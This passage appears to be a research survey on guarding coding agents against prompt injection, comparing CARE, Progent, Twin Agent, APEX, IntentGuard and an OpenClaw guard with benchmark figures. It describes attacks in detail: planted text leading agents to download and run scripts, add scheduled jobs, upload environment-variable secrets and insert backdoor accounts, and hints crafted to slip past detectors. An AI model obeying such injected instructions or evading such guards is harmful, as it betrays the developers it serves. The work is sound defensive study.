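The category check can then flag the command because persistence is outside the expected categories, even though running tests is inside them.

Ranking the categories by danger instead would solve this example but not the general problem. Codex can apply the strictest result because its rules already specify which commands to allow, ask about or forbid. A category check has no such fixed order, since a download may be normal when the task is to install packages but suspicious when the task is to fix a typo. A single label chosen in advance may therefore not be the one that conflicts with the task.

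Using a set of categories can cause more false alarms, because a long command made of many harmless parts has more categories, and any of them could fall outside the expected set. The set also omits any category that the sorter misses in an individual part. If the sorter classifies the persistence hook only as a shell starting a script, for example, the set won't include persistence.

### Results on 549 commands

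Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 harmful and 329 harmless commands. Most of the harmful ones came from Atomic Red Team, the library that AIShellJack also used. Most of the rest came from RedCode-Exec, a collection of attacks for testing coding agents.

CARE caught 167 of the 220 harmful commands, a detection rate of 75.91%. It wrongly blocked three of the 329 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.91%. Of the 170 commands it flagged, 167 were harmful, a precision of 98.2%. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where harmful commands are far rarer than in the test. CARE's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, was 85.64%.

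| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| Full CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

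CARE's mean delay is 2.32 milliseconds. It classifies most commands in well under a millisecond, but the slowest 1% take about 50 milliseconds or more because they wait for the language model. Both delays are negligible compared with the time an agent takes to write its next command.

The language model judged only 23 of the 549 commands in this test. Of the 117 that were unclear at first, CARE blocked 94 under its fixed conditions and sent the other 23 to the model, which blocked 20 and allowed three. All three were harmless copies between machines, like the example above. The improvement from allowing them is too small to rule out chance.

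The language model also could not have caught any of the 53 harmful commands that CARE missed, because they all scored below 0.15 and CARE allowed them without querying the model. Without the model, CARE blocks every unclear command, so adding the model can only let more commands through.

Thirty of the 53 misses were commands that reached outside the project's folder. CARE caught 18 of the 24 persistence commands, while the language model that judged every command caught 23. CARE also caught four of the five commands that downloaded code and ran it, but five commands are too few to say much about remote payloads.

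To find out how much each step contributes, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time from the version without a language model:

| Version | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 75.91% | 84.99% |
| Without structure | 73.18% | 83.20% |
| Without patterns | 60.91% | 75.49% |
| Without paths | 52.73% | 68.04% |
| Without classes | 42.27% | 58.31% |

Removing the classes hurts performance the most, which is good evidence that the kind of operation helps predict harm. But this result probably overstates the effect, because Liu and colleagues had already fixed the thresholds, so removing a step also lowers the scores while the threshold stays at 0.15. A version designed without classes from the start would probably do better than 58.31%.

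Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise the detection rate to 96.82%, but it would also raise the false-positive rate from 1.82% to 23.10%, because 46 harmful and 70 harmless commands scored between those values. Plain network commands score 0.12 on their class alone and unlisted programs score 0.105, so they probably account for many of these 116 commands. Doubling the weight on the class gives the same two rates, which fits this explanation.

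If that is right, CARE's main difficulty is with downloads and unfamiliar programs, where harmful and harmless commands look alike. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

The low false-positive rate was also measured on fairly simple commands. Of the 329 harmless ones, 299 came from NL2Bash, a collection that pairs commands with English descriptions, and only 30 were typical developer commands, such as those for building software or version control. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 small shell tasks, with up to five turns each. It completed 65.33% of them both with CARE and with no protection. This is encouraging, but five turns is much shorter than a coding agent's session.

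### Weaker results on unfamiliar commands

Most of CARE's pattern rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, and most of the harmful commands in the main test illustrate MITRE techniques. Liu and colleagues kept near-identical commands from appearing in both the tuning and test sets, but acknowledge that the sources may still overlap. So they also tested full CARE on commands from other sources, matching each harmful set with as many harmless commands.

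| Harmful commands | Number | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses of ordinary programs, from GTFOBins | 69 | 68.91% | 13.04% |
| Disguised commands | 250 | 88.62% | 11.60% |
| Attacks on published software flaws, from Exploit-DB | 123 | 66.33% | 8.13% |

Judging from the figures, CARE caught about 41 of the 69 GTFOBins commands and 66 of the 123 from Exploit-DB, well below its rate on the main test. The GTFOBins test used programs that Liu and colleagues had not consulted when writing the rules. On Exploit-DB, the filter with 22 text patterns scored an F1 of 81.52%, higher than CARE's, because those attacks repeat a few destructive phrases.

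The false-positive rates are about 9 to 14 times the rate on the main test, partly because Liu and colleagues deliberately drew the harmless commands from a pool in which about a third look dangerous but are not, such as a command that deletes old temporary files. Developers and agents clean up temporary files too, so these false alarms would still occur in practice.

The sandbox test gives the most troubling result about CARE's language model. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to carry out attacks from RedCode-Exec and collected 600 of the commands it wrote. They ran these in an isolated container and measured the share that got past the guard and executed successfully. With no guard, 74.83% of the commands executed successfully. Full CARE cut this to 52.50%, while CARE without its language model cut it to 37.33%.

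The model therefore let through 91 attacks that the fixed rules would have stopped, although it was instructed to answer "dangerous" when unsure. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the same model wrote and judged the attacks. They have not tested a judge from another model family, so the cause is uncertain. For now, a defender who mainly fears attacks would do better to block every unclear command and accept more false alarms.

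Even a 37.33% attack success rate is high, though the test measures harm only roughly. It counts a command as harmful if it runs without an error, regardless of what it achieved. The container also had no access to outside servers, so commands could not download remote payloads.

### General risk and fit with the task

CARE receives the command, the project folder's location and some information about files, but not the developer's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning. It can therefore estimate how dangerous a command usually is, but not whether the command belongs to the current task.

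When a developer asks for a nightly backup, the agent needs to add a scheduled job, which CARE classes as persistence. That class contributes 0.24, which CARE treats as unclear, and the fixed conditions then block the command without consulting the language model. Suppose another developer asks for a reworded README, but a planted instruction leads the agent to download a file from the attacker's server. The download scores 0.12 on its class alone, and CARE allows it. CARE has wrongly blocked the scheduled job and wrongly allowed the download, and changing the scores to fix one error would not fix the other. Comparing each command's categories with those expected for the task could correct both.

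An advantage of leaving the task out is that CARE's fixed rules classify the same command the same way every time, and text planted in an issue or a README cannot change the result.

CARE also evaluates each command without using information from earlier ones. If the agent downloads a file in one command and runs it in the next, CARE treats these as a plain download and an unrelated run of a local file.

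## Working out which categories a task should need

A category check lets harmful commands pass if its expected set is too wide and interrupts ordinary work if the set is too narrow. To get the width right, a defender first needs to know what coding agents normally do.

### What agents do on ordinary work

*Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* categorized the commands mini SWE-agent ran while fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Mini SWE-agent is a simple agent that works entirely through the shell. Reading source files made up 40.1% of its actions, searching the repository 31.0%, and edits, tests and miscellaneous commands the other 28.9%. When the agent started with a summary of the likely files and code, reading fell to 19.2% and searching to 16.7%, while testing rose to 54.8%.

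The proportions therefore depend heavily on what the agent knows at the start. The agent also kept reading and searching throughout its work. A defender can judge whether a category belongs to the task, but shouldn't expect it to appear in a fixed amount or order.

Labels made for studying agents can hide operations that matter for security. Because environment setup counts as miscellaneous here, the figures don't show how often a bug fix involves installing a package. *RepoMirage* (2026) sorts the same agent's commands with fixed rules and counts deleting a file as an edit. The labels in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) are more useful to a defender because installing a package has its own label and deletions count as file operations instead of edits.

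Bug fixing is also narrower than general terminal work. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 commands that act on the system, for example by writing files or running scripts. Of these, 11.6% were `git` commands, 7.0% were `chmod`, which changes file permissions, and 3.0% were `rm`. CARE puts `chmod` in one of its riskier classes, but a check that treated every permission change as unexpected would flag about one in 14 of these commands. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), agents used more than 720 different programs over 11,255 runs, including package managers, download tools and programs that manage services and firewalls. An expected set may have to be that wide, though these tasks were designed for variety and don't show how wide it usually is.

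For real requests, the best evidence comes from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' tool calls, and most of them handled files or version control. A language model sorted the developers' prompts by purpose:

| Purpose of the prompt | Share |
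|---|---|
| Understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Git operations | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Debug | 12.1% |
| Refactor, write tests or set up connections | 13.5% |
| Other | 31.5% |

These developers were early adopters, so other people's requests may differ. Still, the mix of requests is encouraging for a category check, because the most common specific purpose should need little more than reading.

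### Expected sets for four tasks

The sets below are a plausible starting point, based on judgements about typical projects. A defender would have to test them on real sessions.

| Request | Expected categories | Examples outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Explain this code | Read and search project files | Edits, running code, network access |
| Fix a failing test | Read, search, edit project files, run tests | Installing packages, downloads, permission changes |
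| Add a dependency | Read, search, edit project files, run tests, install packages | Other downloads, scheduled jobs, edits outside the project |
| Set up a project | Read, search, edit project files, run tests, install packages, download files, run setup scripts, change permissions inside the project, start local services | Startup files, scheduled jobs, login keys, uploads |

Reading is harmless only if the category excludes secrets. Otherwise, an injection could make the agent print the developer's cloud credentials while it explains some code. Reading credentials therefore needs its own category, which none of these four tasks should normally require.

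The set of categories for fixing a failing test will sometimes be too narrow, because the fix can require installing a missing package. The check would then flag a harmless installation, and the developer would have to approve it. Including installation in every bug-fix set would avoid this interruption, but the agent could then follow an injected instruction to install an attacker's package without being flagged.

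Adding a dependency requires network access, and the package may run its own code during installation. If the task's set of categories included "network" and "execution", it would also allow a command that downloads a script from any website and runs it. A separate category for package managers avoids this.

Setting up a project needs the widest set of categories, and the initialisation command in the 0DIN demonstration would fall within it. But even this set leaves out the usual ways to install a backdoor.

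### Fixed profiles, model-written policies and declared permissions

The simplest way to produce the set is to write a table like the one above in advance and have a program choose a row for each request. Developers can review these profiles before using them, and planted text can't change them. But many requests won't match a row. The eight labels in *SWE-chat* left almost a third of prompts under "other". The check would need a default set for such requests, and a narrow default would interrupt people often, while a wide one would give them little protection.

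A language model can instead write a set for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with tools. A model receives the user's request and a list of the agent's tools, and writes rules that allow or forbid each tool, with conditions on its arguments. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email, with Alice's address and the subject line filled in.

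Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The initial policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% without reducing the share of user tasks the agent completed. This is good evidence that a model can often work out from the request what an agent will need.

The result may not carry over to coding agents, which do much of their work through a shell rather than separate tools like AgentDojo's. Progent's rules can match patterns in a shell command, but attackers can disguise commands to avoid a match. Having the model choose command categories and a separate program sort each command into a category would probably work better.

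The same study compared Progent with a simpler defence, in which a model chose the necessary tools in advance but placed no conditions on their arguments. The simpler defence blocked fewer attacks and reduced utility more. This suggests that a category set would have similar weaknesses, because it may allow package installation without restricting the package's name or source.

The third option is for the user to declare permissions. Progent supports this through fixed policies, which an organisation, developer or user writes by hand and which apply to every task. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, model-written policies reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and handwritten rules reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against the model-written policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.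 A person who knows which tools to trust can exclude the others, but the model didn't know which ones to trust.

Few developers will want to write permissions for every request, though, and standing permissions can be too generous. In Progent, a handwritten rule takes priority over the policy for the task. A developer who permanently allows downloads therefore allows them even when asking for an explanation of some code. Standing prohibitions are safer, because they can only make the set smaller:

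- expected categories = categories the task needs − categories the user always forbids

A sensible design would use fixed profiles for common tasks, a model for the rest, and the user's prohibitions for both.

### Why the set has to come first

The program has to derive the set of categories from the user's request before the agent opens any files, because the attacker can't write that request. If a model picks the categories, it should receive only the request, since the agent's full prompt may already contain a poisoned rules file.

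Suppose the model reads the README before choosing the expected categories, and an attacker has written there that the project needs a scheduled job. The model adds persistence to the expected set. When the agent later tries to create the attacker's job, the check allows it because persistence is in the set.

However, an agent often can't know at the start everything it will need. In the example with Alice's email, the message turns out to contain a request to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the agent now needs three more tools. One of the emails it reads for the summary contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both the legitimate request and the injected one reach the agent as text returned by a tool, so Progent can't distinguish them by their source.

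Progent handles this by treating additions and removals differently. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise the change applies automatically. The same test is very simple for command categories:

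- If every category in the new set is also in the old one, apply the change.
- If the new set contains any additional category, ask for approval.

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. An injection may manipulate the model that proposes changes, but it cannot add a permission without approval.

The protection then depends on who approves the additions. When Shi and colleagues approved all of them automatically, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 2.5% under a policy that never changed. The rate was lower because updates can also tighten a policy, for example by limiting Slack messages to one recipient once the agent knows the user's name there. Rejecting every addition was safer still, but it can stop the agent from finishing tasks that need more access. No attacks succeeded with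 a human reviewer, but the experiment assumed a security-conscious person who would refuse unrestricted access to sensitive tools.

Only 6% of the proposed updates added permissions, so such a reviewer would have few questions to answer. A coding agent might ask more often, since build errors and setup notes regularly reveal new requirements. The questions would also be hard to answer, because a developer who sees that the setup notes call for a download can't easily tell whether the project's maintainer or an attacker wrote that step.

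An approval can also outlast its purpose. If the developer adds downloads to the set so that the agent can fetch one file, a later injection can use the same permission. Approving only the single command would prevent this, but the developer would have to answer more questions.

A new message from the user is a safer reason to widen the set. Sessions in *SWE-chat* typically run over several prompts, and the defender can work out a new set for each one. But some replies only make sense together with the agent's previous message. If an injection leads the agent to propose installing a package and the developer answers "yes, do that", the developer unknowingly approves an action that the attacker chose.

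### When the task is a stranger's issue

When a developer asks the agent to fix a stranger's GitHub issue, the request alone is enough to identify the task as a bug fix. The program can therefore choose a profile and produce the expected set without reading the issue, although the agent usually has to read it to learn what the bug is.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the work between two agents. The Explore Agent reads the issue but cannot run commands. The Safe Agent runs commands and edits the code but never sees the issue. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and can send it a hint of up to 100 characters. Another model checks the hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection. The Safe Agent's prompt also instructs it to treat hints only as background information.

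The design relies on the observation that successful injections against recent models tend to be long. A useful hint can be short because the Safe Agent already has most of the context and needs only enough information to choose its next action.

To test it, Hu and colleagues created SWE-bench-injected from 232 bug-fixing tasks. They added an instruction to each issue telling the agent either to write a secret code to a new file or to delete an existing one. All the agents used GPT-5.2.

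| Agent | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, which reads the issue | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The pair of agents that could not communicate fixed no bugs, because the agent doing the repair did not know what was wrong. Twin Agent fixed about as many bugs as the ordinary agent, at roughly twice the cost.

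Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used a language model to search for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, and added text to the issue telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. The Explore Agent did so every time. The injection detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all tasks. The researchers reran each of the 11 attacks five times and none succeeded again, which suggests that success was partly chance. But an attacker who can post many issues may need only one success, and Twin Agent has no formal guarantee.

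It also protects against only one source of injected text. The Safe Agent reads the repository and the output of its commands directly, so instructions in a README, a dependency or an error message can still reach it.

An expected set would cover some of these other routes, because it applies to every command regardless of which text led to it. But it would not replace Twin Agent, because some attacks use commands that fit the expected categories. The first attack in SWE-bench-injected, for example, creates a file inside the project, which bug fixes often do too.

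Hu and colleagues argue that committing to a complete plan in advance works poorly for software tasks, because an agent has to revise its approach as tests fail. An expected set is less restrictive because it limits only the kinds of operation. An agent fixing a bug can still read, edit and test in any order, as many times as it needs to.

### Requests that leave the action open

When a developer asks for a bug fix, the kind of work is clear even if a stranger supplied the details. Some requests don't specify even that much. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo by how much each request left to outside content:

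- **Fully specified:** the request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user has typed out.
- **Parameter-open:** the request gives the action, but the agent has to find some details elsewhere, such as paying a bill whose amount and recipient are in a file.
- **Action-open:** the request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

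AutoDojo adapts its attacks to the defence by having a language model rewrite an injection over six rounds, with only the earlier versions' success rates as feedback. Ma and colleagues used it against ten defences on banking, Slack and travel tasks. The results below are for an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Utility | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |
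|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Reminder: warns the agent before each tool output | 68.4% | 23.6% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| Spotlighting: marks outside text with delimiters | 59.6% | 33.1% | 51.7% | 70.8% |
| PromptGuard: removes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 30.7% | 56.7% | 75.0% |
| PIGuard: removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI: removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
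| DataFilter: has a model remove injections | 64.9% | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent: limits tool calls by policy | 63.2% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT: limits tool calls to a planned sequence | 49.1% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE: blocks sensitive values from untrusted text | 59.6% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| CaMeL: writes a program from the request and tracks data | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

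Attacks on the defences that filter or mark text succeeded most often on action-open tasks. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, the attacker can write the harmful action as an ordinary entry in that document, which leaves little for a filter to detect. The last four defences restrict what the agent does, and attacks on them succeeded much less often.

The action-open results come from only 24 attack cases based on four user tasks, so the small differences among the last four rows mean little. The pattern was similar on the GitHub and shopping tasks of AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, but not on its everyday tasks.

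Ma and colleagues explain that Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading tools on action-open tasks. For example, a request to work through a to-do list doesn't mention payments or messages, so neither defence permits them. This stops the attack, but it can also stop the agent from doing what is on the list. The restriction has little effect on Progent's utility on AgentDojo, because only four of the 57 user tasks are action-open. On AgentDyn, Progent reduced the utility of the GPT-4o-mini agent from 46.7% to 6.7%. On the GitHub tasks, utility fell from 65.0% to 15.0%, which is a bad sign for coding agents. Only a fifth of AgentDyn's tasks are action-open, so Progent must also have blocked necessary steps in more specific tasks.

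If a developer asks the agent to do whatever is in a project's to-do file, the request doesn't indicate whether the task needs an installation or a download. A category check that allows only reading would block most of the work, and one that allows every category would block nothing. If the program reads the file to find out what the task needs, anyone who can edit the file can choose the expected categories.

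The developer can resolve this by making the request more specific. The agent could first read the file with read-only permission, then list the jobs it found and the categories each one needs. The developer would choose which jobs to do, and the program would fix the expected set of categories based on that choice. An attacker could still add a plausible job to the list, but the developer would see it before the agent had permission to carry it out.

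## Comparing the command with the task

The category check needs two sets. A sorter works out K(c), the categories of the proposed command c. From the user's request, the defender works out E(t), the expected categories for the task t. The rule is then short:

- flag c if K(c) is not a subset of E(t)

A single unexpected category is enough to flag a command, however many of its other categories the task needs.

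If the sorter doesn't recognise a command and returns no categories, K(c) is empty, and the check allows the command because the empty set is a subset of every set. The sorter should instead put such commands in an "unknown" category that no expected set contains. The check will then flag every program that isn't on the list of known programs, so the defender has to keep that list long.

Mistakes in K(c) cause the same problems as mistakes in the expected set. If the sorter misses a category, a harmful command may pass, and if it adds one that doesn't apply, the check may flag a harmless command.

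### Fixing a date-parsing test

Suppose a developer asks the agent to "fix the failing date-parsing test". The expected categories are reading, searching, editing project files and running tests. The agent might propose any of these commands:

| Proposed command | K(c) | Categories outside E(t) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the date-parsing tests | Run tests | None | Allow |
| Download a script and run it | Download files, run downloaded code | Both | Flag |
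| Add a job that runs a script every night | Persistence | Persistence | Flag |
| Install a missing date library | Install packages | Install packages | Flag |

The check flags the download without determining what the script does. Splitting the attack into two commands doesn't help the attacker much, because the download is unexpected on its own. CARE would allow the download.

The very same scheduled job would pass if the request were for a nightly backup, because E(t) would then include persistence.

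The flagged installation may well be harmless, and the categories alone aren't enough to determine whether it is. The harness still has to decide how to handle the command.

### Blocking, asking or returning a refusal

The harness could block the flagged command and end the turn. This is safe, but every false alarm then leaves the developer's task unfinished. Some evidence of this effect comes from *APEX* (2026), a defence that turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted actions. Without APEX's procedure for recovering after a refusal, the agent completed 62.2% of attacked tasks on one benchmark instead of 85.1%, and 48.2% instead of 75.5% on another. Attack success hardly changed, so stopping early made the agent almost no safer.

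The harness could instead refuse the command, tell the agent and let it carry on. The agent may find another way to fix the test, or drop the injected step and return to its work. This works well only if false alarms are rare. Liu and colleagues tested this on 300 small shell tasks. Granite Guardian, the IBM safety model with a false-positive rate of 45.9%, refused 529 commands, while CARE refused only four. With Granite Guardian, the agent needed an average of 2.86 turns per task, compared with 1.69 without a guard, and completed 49.3% of the tasks instead of 65.3%.

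After a refusal, the injected instruction is also still in the agent's prompt, so the agent may pursue the same goal with a different command. A detailed refusal could make this worse, because an agent that learns its command was blocked for persistence may try a method that the sorter doesn't classify as persistence.

APEX deals with this by starting a fresh agent when it can't correct the refused action. The new agent receives the user's request, a record of the work already done and the information that passed the checks, but not the old conversation. APEX allows one restart for each cause of refusal and abandons that part of the task if the same problem comes back. On a benchmark with 2,040 attacks, APEX blocked the injected action every time and got the agent back to the user's task in all but 11 cases. Restarting a coding agent would lose a lot of useful context about the repository,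 so restarts are probably better kept for strong signs of an attack.

The remaining option is to ask the user. A category check can make the question fairly specific, such as "You asked for a test to be fixed. The agent wants to create a scheduled job. Allow it?" The program should write this question from the request and the category, because an agent asked to explain why it needs the job may repeat the attacker's story.

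These responses can differ by category. For the date-parsing test, a reasonable policy would be to refuse the scheduled job, return a short refusal for the download, and ask about the installation, since tests often fail because a package is missing.

### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have tested this bare rule on shell commands, so its detection and false-positive rates are unknown. The available evidence comes from related defences, most of which compare more than categories.

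*PromptSleuth* (2025) is the closest in form, and looks for injections in text before an agent acts on it. A language model lists the tasks in the trusted prompt and in the new text, summarising each in two to five words, and decides whether they are related. One unrelated task is enough to flag the whole text. For an assistant that manages email, replying to a message is related, but sending an API token or disabling antivirus software is not.

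This would be awkward for a coding agent, because ordinary files describe a lot of work unrelated to the current request. For example, an agent fixing a test may read a README that explains how to deploy the project, without deploying anything. A check on commands only has to examine what the agent tries to do.

Tool Filter, the simple defence that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent, is nearly a category check, but it restricts tools instead of command categories, and the agent never sees the tools that the model leaves out. *APEX* reports new results for Tool Filter alongside three defences that also examine the details of each action. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

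| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | Agent Security Bench: tasks completed | Agent Security Bench: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Tool Filter | 21.7% | 0.2% | 47.1% | 15.3% |
| Task Shield | 43.3% | 0.3% | 78.4% | 14.5% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |

Tool Filter stopped almost every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent could then complete only about a fifth of the tasks, which is the most worrying result for a category check. If the model leaves out one tool that the task needs, the agent can't finish and has no way to ask for it. A category check should do better, since categories are broader than individual tools and the harness can ask the user about a flagged command, but nobody has measured how much better.

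Restricting an agent in advance doesn't have to make it much less useful. Progent barely reduced task completion on AgentDojo, though it did much worse on Agent Security Bench. All these results come from APEX's own evaluation, and the competing defences may not have been at their best.

### Does the action serve the user's goal?

Feiran Jia and colleagues published Task Shield in 2025. According to *APEX*, it uses a language model to extract every instruction from the text the agent reads. The model then scores each instruction, and each action the agent proposes, for whether it contributes to the user's task. Task Shield has no list of permitted categories; it rejects an action if all its scores are zero. There is no public implementation, so *APEX* rebuilt it from the published description.

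A scheduled job contributes nothing to the date-parsing test, so Task Shield should reject it, as a category check would. Installing the missing library does contribute, so Task Shield should allow it and avoid the false alarm. But an attacker can make a harmful step look like a contribution.

The TrustLift attacks test something like this in an agent that uses several skills, one of which returns a security assessment that makes a harmful installation look legitimate. All 401 attacks succeeded with no defence, and 78.6% succeeded with Task Shield. A category check would stop such an installation only if the user's request didn't require installing anything, but in that case a reassuring report couldn't change the result.

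Cong, Qiao and colleagues, in *IntentGuard*, check both the agent's plan and its individual actions against the user's request. They store the request word for word, so that no model can distort it by paraphrasing. IntentGuard then works in stages:

1. A language model checks whether the plan is plainly malicious. If it is, IntentGuard stops the task.
2. The model checks whether the plan has drifted from the request. If it has, the agent must write a new plan.
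3. Before each action, the model checks the tool against general safety rules.
4. The model then looks at the last five tool calls together, in case harmless steps add up to a harmful one.

If either tool check fails, the agent has to replan. When a single tool caused the failure, IntentGuard also sends the agent the reason. If the plan still fails after two rewrites, IntentGuard stops and notifies the user.

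Cong and colleagues give the example of a command that archives the temporary folder. A guard with fixed rules blocks it because the folder is off limits, but IntentGuard allows it because the user asked the agent to clean up and free some space. The example covers only one task. By the same reasoning, IntentGuard should block the command if the developer has asked only for the date-parsing test, since archiving the folder would serve no purpose.

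About 6% of attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded when GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini did the checking, compared with 71.5% without a guard. This is weaker evidence about planted text than it looks, because in at least the simplest of the attacks, the attacker's instruction was added to the user's own prompt. The threat model here assumes that nobody has tampered with that prompt.

The benchmark's tools include some shell utilities, and system administration was the one area where IntentGuard did badly. It still stopped more attacks there than a defence that rewrites the prompt, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Cong and colleagues suggest that requests phrased like commands make the user's intent harder to work out. Developers write many such requests, so IntentGuard may also do badly with coding agents.

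The agent completed about 76% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and Cong and colleagues conclude that the false-positive rate can't exceed the remaining 24%. That doesn't follow, because when IntentGuard wrongly refuses an action, the agent can replan and still finish the task. The completion rate doesn't reflect those false alarms.

IntentGuard also needs many model calls. By Cong and colleagues' formula, the number grows as R × (2 + 2n), where R is the limit on rewrites and n is the number of actions. For a plan of 10 actions and a limit of two rewrites, that is 44 calls. A category check needs at most one model call to choose the expected set, and the comparison itself takes almost no time.

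### A layered guard that ignores the request

A guard can have an "intent" check and still never look at what the user wanted. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, built a layered guard for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs shell commands on the user's machine:

- An allowlist passes commands known to be safe, such as listing files, unless they touch a sensitive path.
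- A judge, which can be a set of rules or a language model, looks for signs of bad intent in the command, such as encoded text that it decodes and runs.
- A set of 35 patterns covers known attack methods, including scheduled jobs and changes to startup files.
- A person has to approve commands above a chosen level of risk.

The guard also blocks high-risk tools from running outside a sandbox. The strict policy requires approval for medium-risk commands, the standard policy only for high-risk ones, and the permissive policy only for critical ones. If nobody answers in time, the guard blocks the command.

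Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models, using the strict policy. Without the guard, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped 83.0% of the attacks and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped 17.0%. The guard raised these figures to 91.5% and 19.1%.

The combined figures make the guard's small contribution hard to see. The published rates imply that the six models together failed to stop 156 attacks and that the guard caught 18 of them, or about 12%. It caught four of the eight attacks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to stop, but only one of the 39 that DeepSeek V3.2 failed to stop. All 47 scenarios were attacks, so the test gives no false-positive rate. Shan and colleagues leave tests with real human operators to future work.

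The guard's performance depends heavily on which attacks it faces. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the command filter from a four-layer OpenClaw guard, probably this one, and tested it on their 549 commands. It caught 57.3% of the harmful commands and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones.

One scenario shows how comparing commands with the user's request could have helped. The user asks the agent to summarise a file that contains hidden instructions to collect the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, and upload them to the attacker. Claude and Qwen refused, but Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 carried out the instructions even with the guard active. Summarising a file only requires reading, so a category check would have flagged the upload, provided the sorter recognised it as one.

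### A contract compiled from the request

*APEX* goes much further than categories. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the actions the agent may take and where the details of each action may come from. It never changes during the task. Roughly, the rule is:

- reject an action unless some clause of the contract permits it and can account for every one of its details

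In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice announces a €100 increase, but an attacker has added an instruction to change the recipient's account. The contract lets the agent change the payment, but the agent may take only the increase from the notice and must take the recipient from the existing payment.

The agent follows the injection and proposes a payment of €1,200 to the attacker's account. APEX can justify the amount by adding €100 to the current rent, but it can't justify the recipient, so it rejects the payment. It then restores the original account, and the user's request goes through. A category check would have allowed the payment to the attacker, because the user had asked to change a payment.

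APEX has a second mechanism for cases where the contract is too loose to help. In a test with a poisoned skill, the user asked for a Python login script. The skill's database guide included an instruction to add an emergency administrator with a fixed name and password, which would have been a backdoor. The contract allowed the agent to write the script and couldn't specify every line of code. But before the agent read the guide, APEX had replaced the name and password with unique tokens. When the tokens appeared in the proposed script, APEX rejected it and started a fresh agent, which wrote a script without the extra account.

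The designers tested APEX on six benchmarks. No attacks succeeded on five of them, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. None of the six is described as giving the agent an open shell. Five test separate tools, MCP servers or combinations of skills. The sixth, SkillInject, is closest to a coding agent's work because its skills include scripts that the agent can run, and the attackers' aims include running unauthorised code and creating backdoors.

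The 0.56% is one success in 180 SkillInject attacks, and it involved no harmful command. The poisoned skill contained an instruction to slant an economic report in favour of the United States, and the agent followed it using only permitted actions.

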